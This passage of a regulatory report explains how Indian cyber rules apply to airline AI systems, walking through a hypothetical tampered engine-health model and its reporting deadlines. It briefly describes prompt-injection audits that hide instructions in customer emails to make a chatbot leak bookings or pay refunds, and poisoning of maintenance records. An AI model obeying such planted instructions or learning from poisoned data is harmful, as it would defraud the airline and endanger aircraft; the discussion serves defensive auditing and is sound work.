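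These limits suit software libraries better than trained models, which a supplier may need weeks to retrain. The commentary on Mondaq says that the 12-hour limit allows an organisation to mitigate a flaw instead of patching it. An airline could therefore meet the limit by taking away the chatbot's power to issue refunds, or by returning to standard inspections while the supplier repairs a fault predictor. (On an aircraft, a fast patch may also conflict with the need for airworthiness approval.)

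The limits are recommendations, although Digital Terminal's headline uses the word "mandates". CERT-In writes that organisations "are encouraged" to follow the blueprint according to their own risks, and the commentary on Mondaq notes that no statutory rule-making provision supports the blueprint. Digital Terminal also reports that the 12-hour limit applies "wherever feasible".

CERT-In has since reported attacks of the kind it had in mind. In an advisory of 20 November 2026 that did not name aviation, it said it had found attackers using AI agents against companies, government bodies and universities. In some cases, the attackers used the agents to study software updates and quickly prepare attacks on the flaws those updates fix.

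The same advisory describes thefts in which attackers changed business records so that the normal payment process sent them the money. Each payment passed the usual checks because the system was working correctly from false records. Poisoned maintenance records would mislead a fault predictor in a similar way, and CERT-In's advice to verify the underlying records would help against both.

### Suppliers and manufacturers

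In June 2026, CERT-In published guidelines for equipment manufacturers, software vendors, cloud providers and other technology suppliers operating in India, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *CERT-In calls for AI-assisted security testing, faster patches*, a reposted news report. Under the guidelines, these companies should test their products with AI, disclose critical vulnerabilities immediately and deliver patches faster. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, mentioned the guidelines to Parliament in July, ANI reported in *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026).

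CERT-In calls the documents "guidelines / recommendations", although the news report says that they "will require" vendors to do these things. The guidelines could still help an airline, which has no general legal right to learn about weaknesses in a supplier's model. The airline can cite them when it negotiates a contract, and a supplier that refuses would have to explain why it won't follow the national agency's advice. As with reports under Part-IS, the contract should state that false training data counts as a weakness.

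### The AI security audit guidelines

CERT-In's most detailed text on AI came out on 4 November 2026. Under it, organisations in every sector should classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The classification depends on:

- how severe a security incident would be;
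- how much the system decides by itself;
- how sensitive the affected data is, how much of it there is and how exposed it is;
- whether the organisation could reverse the damage or recover the data.

The tier determines how deep, frequent and independent the audits should be. It also affects documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Audits at every tier should cover nine domains, including governance, data quality, privacy, model risk management, fairness and explainability. Smaller companies are not exempt for high-risk and critical systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026).

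Neither newspaper gives the exact boundaries between the tiers or the tests for each one, so the placements below are estimates based on the four factors.

| System | Main considerations | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only gives gate and boarding times | Little harm, no personal data, easy to correct | Low |
| Chatbot that can change bookings and pay refunds | Acts by itself, holds many passengers' data, and a leak is permanent | High |
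| Engine-health model that only adds inspections | A person decides, and scheduled inspections continue | Low or moderate |
| Engine-health model that justifies fewer inspections | A hidden fault could endanger an aircraft | High or critical |

The result may depend on how an organisation combines the factors. Suppose an airline scores each one from 1 to 4. The engine-health model that justifies fewer inspections might get 4 for severity, 2 for autonomy, 1 for data and 2 for reversibility, because the airline can still inspect the engine until it fails. The chatbot that pays refunds might get 2, 4, 4 and 3 on the same factors. The model would average 2.25 and the chatbot 3.25, which would put the chatbot a full step above the system that could endanger an aircraft. Using each system's highest score would avoid this, but both would then count as critical. In aviation, a severe effect on safety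 should probably decide the tier by itself.

The two systems also need different tests. Auditors could hide instructions in customers' emails and see whether the chatbot discloses a booking or pays a refund. They should try many times, since an attack that works in 0.5% of attempts would probably fail in all of 100 attempts. To test the engine-health model, they could compare its training data with workshop reports, insert false readings into a copy of the system and check whether engineers notice. Fairness tests, which matter for face recognition, have little relevance to this model.

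Organisations should also keep audit logs for 180 days, synchronise the clocks of all their AI components and make sure training data, settings, prompts and changes can be "traced and independently verified". This tracing goes well beyond the 2022 directions and would help organisations investigate poisoning.

180 days may be too short for a model that predicts slow wear. If someone falsified a maintenance record in January and the engine failed in October, the airline could already have deleted the log that showed who changed it. Part-IS requires European airlines to keep their risk and incident records for at least five years. An Indian airline could sensibly keep its logs of changes to training data for as long as it uses any model trained on that data.

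### Whether the November guidelines are binding

Hindustan Times reports that the November guidelines name no legal provision, no start date and no consequence for organisations that ignore them. Consistent with this, CERT-In's website lists the 2022 text as "Directions by CERT-In under Section 70B" but the November text simply as guidelines. The title does not settle whether the November guidelines are binding, because CERT-In calls the 2025 audit guidelines binding even though their title also lacks the word "directions".

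Business Standard describes many of the new guidelines' recommendations as things companies "must" do. Some are mandatory whatever the status of the guidelines, because the 2022 directions already require an airline to keep 180 days of logs, synchronise its clocks and report attacks on AI. The directions do not require the risk tiers, the nine audit domains or the tracing of training data, so an airline that left these out would probably commit no offence.

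### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released these guidelines in November 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau, the ministry set up the drafting committee in July and instructed it to draw on existing laws. The guidelines contain seven principles: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable design, and safety and resilience. They also propose a group of senior officials to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise the group, and a national database of AI incidents.

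The guidelines ask companies to obey existing law, adopt voluntary safeguards, publish information about risks and give people a way to complain. They create no direct duty because the ministry did not issue them under any Act, and they contain no offence or penalty. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now and that existing laws and sector regulators can deal with most risks.

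They will therefore affect airlines mainly if an aviation regulator acts on them. The telecom regulator has begun to do this in its sector. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the regulator released draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecom systems on 30 October 2026. DGCA and BCAS have published nothing similar. The proposed incident database could help aviation even without new rules, since the industry has no public record of attacks on its trained models.

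### Detailed guidance or clear duties

CERT-In can publish guidance much faster than the government can change a law, and the guidance can be much more detailed. Rule 49 requires an airline to protect its critical systems but doesn't explain how to protect a trained model. The November guidelines give the airline a list of subjects to check, which a BCAS inspector without specialist knowledge could also use. Guidance may also have some indirect legal effect, because the Data Protection Board may well consider whether an airline followed CERT-In's advice when deciding whether its security was reasonable.

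The main objection is that operators cannot tell what they have to do. One airline might spend ₹2 crore a year auditing its models and be at a disadvantage to a competitor that spends nothing, and CERT-In might have no power to penalise the competitor. Confusion could also weaken compliance with the rules that are binding. Managers who learn that one "must" from CERT-In carries no penalty may assume the same about the 2022 directions, which it is a crime to ignore.

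This objection matters little for the blueprint or the manufacturers' guidelines, which CERT-In openly presents as recommendations, but it is serious for the two sets of audit guidelines. CERT-In could resolve it with a short direction that states which parts are binding, on whom and from what date. It could start with high-risk and critical systems, where an attack would do the most harm, and leave the rest as advice.

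BCAS could act sooner, for aviation alone, by issuing a direction under rule 62 that requires a yearly test of critical AI systems. It would also be better placed than CERT-In to decide that a model used to skip engine inspections belongs in a higher tier than a chatbot that pays refunds.

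## What must an Indian airline do when one of its AI systems is compromised?

The airline has to stop relying on the system, make its aircraft safe and report to several authorities, with the first report due within six hours. No single Indian rule sets out the whole response. The hypothetical case below shows how the duties apply together.

At 09:00 on a Monday in December 2026, a software supplier calls an Indian airline that flies 60 twin-engined airliners. Three weeks earlier, an intruder altered the supplier's cloud model that monitors the airline's engines. The model has since reported vibration about 30% below its true level, but no engine has failed. The intruder also copied a file with the names, phone numbers and licence numbers of 1,400 of the airline's engineers.

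The airline inspects some engines less often because it relies on the model, so the false readings may have led engineers to skip inspections they should have done. Its maintenance arm holds an EASA approval and uses the same model on a European customer's aircraft, so the EU's Part-IS rules also apply.

### The first hour

The airline should withdraw the model from use without waiting to find out how the intruder got in. A duty manager tells the maintenance planners, the engineers on shift and the European customer to ignore the model's predictions, including any lists it produced earlier that day. The IT team cuts the connection to the supplier and changes the passwords and keys the supplier's system used.

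The airline should ask the supplier to take the altered model offline and keep it, because the file is the best evidence of what the intruder changed. The supplier may otherwise want to overwrite it straight away.

Engineers then return to the vibration limits in the engine maker's manual and the standard inspection intervals in the airline's approved maintenance programme. Inspecting more often normally needs no new approval, but an airline that deleted the standard intervals from its programme when it adopted the model has no approved intervals to return to and must ask DGCA for an urgent amendment. A safer programme keeps the standard intervals and allows longer ones only while the model is in use and passing its checks.

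### Which aircraft to inspect

If the model reports 70% of the true vibration, a reading of 2.8 units means a true level of 4.0. If the limit in the manual is 4.0, every engine that the model put at 2.8 or more in the past three weeks may have been over the limit.

This gives the airline a quick first list, but the 30% is only the supplier's estimate, and the error may differ between engines. Within a few hours, the airline should use conventional software to recalculate the readings from the raw sensor recordings. It should also compare some recordings with data still stored on the aircraft, in case the intruder changed the recordings too.

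Suppose the recalculation gives this result for the 120 engines:

| Condition of the engine | Number | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|
| Over the manual's vibration limit | 3 | Keeps the aircraft on the ground until engineers have done what the manual requires |
| Within the limit, but past its standard inspection | 14 | Inspects it before the next flight, unless DGCA allows a short extension |
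| Neither | 103 | Returns it to the standard schedule |

At four hours per inspection, the first two groups need 68 hours of work, or about a day for three teams. The airline may want extensions for some of the 14 engines to avoid cancelling flights. It should not request an extension if both engines on an aircraft are overdue, because the same hidden fault could affect both. If an aircraft with an engine over the limit is already in the air, the airline should contact the crew, who can watch the vibration reading in the cockpit.

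### Evidence and the first reports

While engineers work on the aircraft, the IT team and the supplier preserve:

- the altered model, the last version before the change, and the digital fingerprints of both;
- the training data, settings and record of changes for each version;
- everything the model received and produced during the three weeks;
- the sign-in logs of both companies.

They should also stop any automatic deletion. If the companies keep only the required 180 days of logs and the intruder first got in 175 days ago, the entries that show how it happened could be deleted in five days.

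The airline must report to CERT-In by 15:00 on Monday. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require an organisation to report an incident within six hours of noticing it or learning of it from someone else. Here, the six hours run from the supplier's call, not from the intrusion three weeks earlier.

The airline will not have all the facts by then. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) let an organisation report what it has and send the rest within a reasonable time. A useful first report would include the time of the call, the supplier's account of the change, the theft of the staff file, and the steps taken so far.

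On the same day, the airline should notify BCAS, DGCA, EASA and the engine maker. The full reports to DGCA and EASA are due within 72 hours, by 09:00 on Thursday. By then the inspections should have shown whether any engine is damaged.

### Restoring the model

The airline should restore a version of the model whose fingerprint matches one that the airline recorded independently when the supplier released it. Even the version from just before the known change may be unsafe, because the intruder may have entered the supplier's system earlier. The supplier also has to close the route the intruder used, or someone could attack the restored model in the same way.

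The airline then retests the model on old records with known results. If the model finds every fault in 300 records of engines with high vibration, the airline can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. The model could then run for a few weeks without affecting any decision while engineers compare its readings with conventional calculations. When the airline starts relying on the model again, it could at first use the results only to add inspections, and later also to skip them.

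The three weeks of false readings can also damage the next model. Engineers may have recorded engines as healthy because the altered model raised no warning. If the supplier trains on those records, the new model could learn to classify high vibration as harmless. The supplier should leave these records out until inspections confirm the condition of each engine.

### Who must be told, and by when

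| Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Legal source | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | A listed cyber incident, including a data breach or an attack on AI | 6 hours after noticing it or hearing of it | CERT-In's directions of April 2022 | Binding |
| BCAS | A security occurrence or incident | None in the rule; BCAS sets it by direction | Rule 51, Aircraft (Security) Rules, 2023 | Binding |
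| DGCA | A condition that endangers an aircraft | Immediately if serious; otherwise 72 hours | DGCA's Civil Aviation Requirements | Binding |
| EASA | An information security incident or vulnerability that may be a significant risk to aviation safety | Notification as soon as known; report within 72 hours; follow-up once the airline has decided on its remedies | Part-IS, clause IS.I.OR.230 | Binding on the approved maintenance arm |
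| Data Protection Board and the people affected | A breach of personal data | Without delay; details to the Board within 72 hours | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, and 2025 Rules | Not until May 2027 |

Rule 51 requires every entity to report "as specified by the Director General", meaning the head of BCAS. The rule contains no deadline in hours, so the airline has to look for one in the mostly confidential directions and security documents that BCAS has sent it. If it finds none, it should report the same day. The altered model should count as a security occurrence, because the term covers any unlawful interference that jeopardises aviation safety, and even the discovery of a weakness that may endanger aviation security.

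An airline's duty to report to DGCA is less clear, because it concerns the condition of aircraft, and an altered model on a supplier's computer is not an aircraft defect. An engine that flew above its vibration limit is more clearly a defect. The Tribune's *After AI crash DGCA tightens protocols for defect reporting* (the "AI" is Air India) lists engine structural failure and any imminent safety hazard among the events that airlines must report immediately to DGCA and the manufacturer. Airlines must also send manufacturers information about service difficulties within three days. If an investigation lasts more than a month, they must send progress updates to DGCA's regional airworthiness office.

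When the new aircraft rules take effect on 1 January 2027, the airline should check whether DGCA has changed any of these deadlines.

The European Commission's text confirms the 72-hour reporting deadline for Part-IS and allows a later report only in "exceptional circumstances". For a maintenance organisation in India, the authority that receives the report is EASA. The airline's maintenance arm must also report to the designer of the affected system, in this case the supplier that raised the alarm. The maintenance arm should not assume that its 18-month transition period postpones this duty.

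For now, the airline has to report the theft of the staff file only to CERT-In, because the Data Protection Board's reporting rules are not yet in force. The airline should warn the engineers anyway. Someone who knows an engineer's name and licence number could impersonate that engineer to a help desk and get into the maintenance system.

### Interference with satellite navigation

DGCA has a separate and much faster procedure for GNSS interference. It has required reports since November 2023, and the Airports Authority of India's *India's Preparedness for Mitigation of GNSS RFI* (2026) counts 1,951 of them over the next two years. On 10 November 2025, after the spoofing around Delhi, DGCA told pilots, airlines and controllers there to report each event within 10 minutes. According to Rediff (2025), this was the first specific deadline DGCA had set.

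Pilots found parts of the procedure unclear, and DGCA issued an addendum a week later. Shieff (2025), in *Delhi GPS Interference*, gives the revised steps:

1. If the crew detect interference before they begin their descent, they tell air traffic control as soon as possible and inform the airline's responsible manager by any available means. The manager then notifies DGCA immediately.
2. If they detect it during the descent or discover it after landing, they tell the manager as part of their normal duties after the flight. The manager then notifies DGCA.

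The second step spares pilots from filling in reports during the busiest part of a flight, but reports made this way will usually miss the 10-minute target. DGCA's slides *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* also describe relaying the information within 10 minutes as "challenging". A report has to include the time, route, coordinates, aircraft, type of interference and equipment affected.

The sources differ on where the 10-minute deadline applies. The notice Rediff quotes refers to the area in and around Delhi's airport, while DGCA's slides refer to the Delhi flight information region, which covers much of northern India. An airline would be safer following the wider reading. Elsewhere in India, crews must still report interference, but the 10-minute limit doesn't apply. It is also unclear whether the procedure is legally binding, because the 2023 document is an "advisory circular",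 yet DGCA describes it as mandating reports. Shieff notes that DGCA's aim is timely reporting, not enforcement.

An airline that files a GNSS report must also report to CERT-In if it finds signs of an attack on its own computers. CERT-In's list of incidents includes "spoofing", but its FAQs describe spoofing as a way of stealing an identity, so false satellite signals alone may not qualify.

### When a wrong output is a cyber incident

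Models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, and an airline cannot report every wrong prediction. CERT-In's FAQs define a cyber security incident as a "real or suspected" event that breaks a security policy and leads to unauthorised access, disruption, or unauthorised use or changes. A suspected breach of this kind therefore counts as an incident, but a wrong output with an ordinary explanation does not.

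Running old records through the model again can help the airline decide. If the model gives different answers to the same records, the model or its software has changed. If the supplier has not released an update, the airline should treat the change as a suspected attack and start the six-hour reporting clock. If the answers are the same but new predictions are wrong, the cause may be false input data, a faulty sensor, or model drift. A sensible next step is to compare the raw readings with those from another sensor.

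Suppose an engineer had noticed an unusual fall in vibration warnings ten days before the supplier called. If the engineer suspected tampering and told a manager, CERT-In could argue that the airline noticed the incident then. If the airline investigated and found a reasonable explanation, it should have a dated record of why it did not report. Part-IS also requires organisations to keep records of events they may need to reassess later.

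An attack that uses only false inputs is harder to classify, because the attacker may not have gained access to anything. The 2022 directions list "malicious/suspicious activities" that affect AI systems, and the FAQs give deceptive data and "environment manipulation" as examples. That wording could cover a printed pattern beside a runway. But the FAQs define an incident as involving unauthorised access, use, changes or disruption, and they are not a legal document. An airline that suspects a deliberate attack should report it and let CERT-In decide.

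The FAQs also appear to apply the six-hour limit only to certain incidents, such as data breaches and incidents that affect human safety. The engine case qualifies on both grounds, but a chatbot tricked into paying one false refund might not. The directions contain no such exception, and CERT-In's November 2026 guidelines call for all AI-related security incidents to be reported within six hours, according to Business Standard.

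The FAQs do not require an airline to report a weakness to CERT-In if nobody has exploited it, for example when a researcher shows the airline how to mislead its engine model. Part-IS does require a report to EASA if the weakness may be a significant risk to safety, and BCAS's rule may also apply.

### When the supplier has the evidence

The airline and the supplier must each report to CERT-In. According to CERT-In, whoever notices an incident must report it, and a company cannot transfer this duty by contract. The duty also overrides any confidentiality clause, so the supplier cannot stop the airline from reporting. CERT-In says its directions apply to foreign companies too, though it may have trouble enforcing them abroad.

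Each company's six-hour deadline starts when that company learns of the change. If the supplier discovered it on Saturday, the supplier's deadline passed long before it called the airline on Monday. The delay did not shorten the airline's deadline, but if each of the 60 aircraft makes five flights a day, it allowed about 600 more flights with false engine readings.

The airline must report even if it has no evidence beyond the phone call. The CERT-In directions also let the agency demand information by a deadline it sets. If only the supplier has the logs, the airline may be unable to answer, so its best protection is a contract that gives it a copy. Under Part-IS, the maintenance arm must also cooperate on investigations with organisations that contribute significantly to its security.

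### Fast patches and approved software

In this case, the supplier can replace the engine model quickly because it runs on ground computers. If the intruder had instead exploited a flaw in the aircraft unit that records vibration and sends the data to the ground, a fix could take weeks or months. The airline has no right to change that unit's software, which is part of an approved design, so the manufacturer would have to write a correction, test it and get it approved.

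CERT-In recommends that operators "patch, mitigate, or remove exposure" within 12 hours, so an airline can meet the limit without changing the software. Where no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolating the system, restricting access or turning off the affected feature.

The airline could switch off the unit's wireless link and have engineers collect the data by cable. If that were not enough, it could stop using the unit and return to standard inspections. Disabling equipment can affect safety, so these steps need an approved basis. This is normally the minimum equipment list, which shows which equipment may be out of use, for how long and with what precautions. If the aircraft cannot fly safely without the equipment, the airline has to ground it until the manufacturer provides a solution.

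CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026) allow more time for operational technology (computers that monitor or control physical equipment). They suggest 7 to 15 days to fix a critical flaw that attackers could probably exploit with AI, and 15 to 30 days for other critical flaws. They also warn that a fix should not harm safety. The guidelines do not mention aircraft, and approval of a fix could easily take longer than 30 days, so an airline should plan for a long period without the affected system.

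### What has to be in place beforehand

Much of this response depends on rights that the airline must negotiate before an incident. CERT-In's guidelines for suppliers recommend many of them, including early notice to customers, preserved evidence, a way to return to an earlier version, and customer audits. The guidelines are not binding, so the airline needs these terms in its contract. The time limits below are suggestions.

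| Contract term | What it would have done in this case |
|---|---|
| The supplier telephones a 24-hour number within two hours of suspecting an attack, including false training data | Brought the warning forward from Monday to Saturday |
| The supplier preserves logs and altered models, and delivers copies within a day | Let the airline answer CERT-In's questions |
| The supplier announces each new version and sends its fingerprint separately | Helped the airline detect the change and choose a safe version |
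| The supplier keeps earlier versions for at least a year and can restore them | Shortened the time without a model |
| The airline keeps its own copy of the raw sensor data in a usable format | Let engineers identify the 17 engines without the supplier |
| The airline, its auditors and the authorities may inspect the supplier's systems | Allowed an independent check before the model returned to service |
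| The supplier explains the cause and sends regular updates until recovery | Supplied details for the later reports |

The airline also has to practise its response. CERT-In recommends table-top exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and tests of whether backups can be restored. An exercise for a compromised AI system could start with a supplier's call at 02:00 on a Sunday. The duty manager should be authorised to withdraw the model without waking the head of engineering, and the team should be able to write a CERT-In report from incomplete facts within six hours.

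A second exercise should test whether the airline can work without the model. If the model normally saves 30 inspections a week, returning to the standard schedule adds 120 hours of work a week. An airline without that spare capacity needs an agreement with another maintenance company or a plan for which flights it would cancel. Engineers could also put false vibration readings into a copy of the system and record how long it takes anyone to notice.
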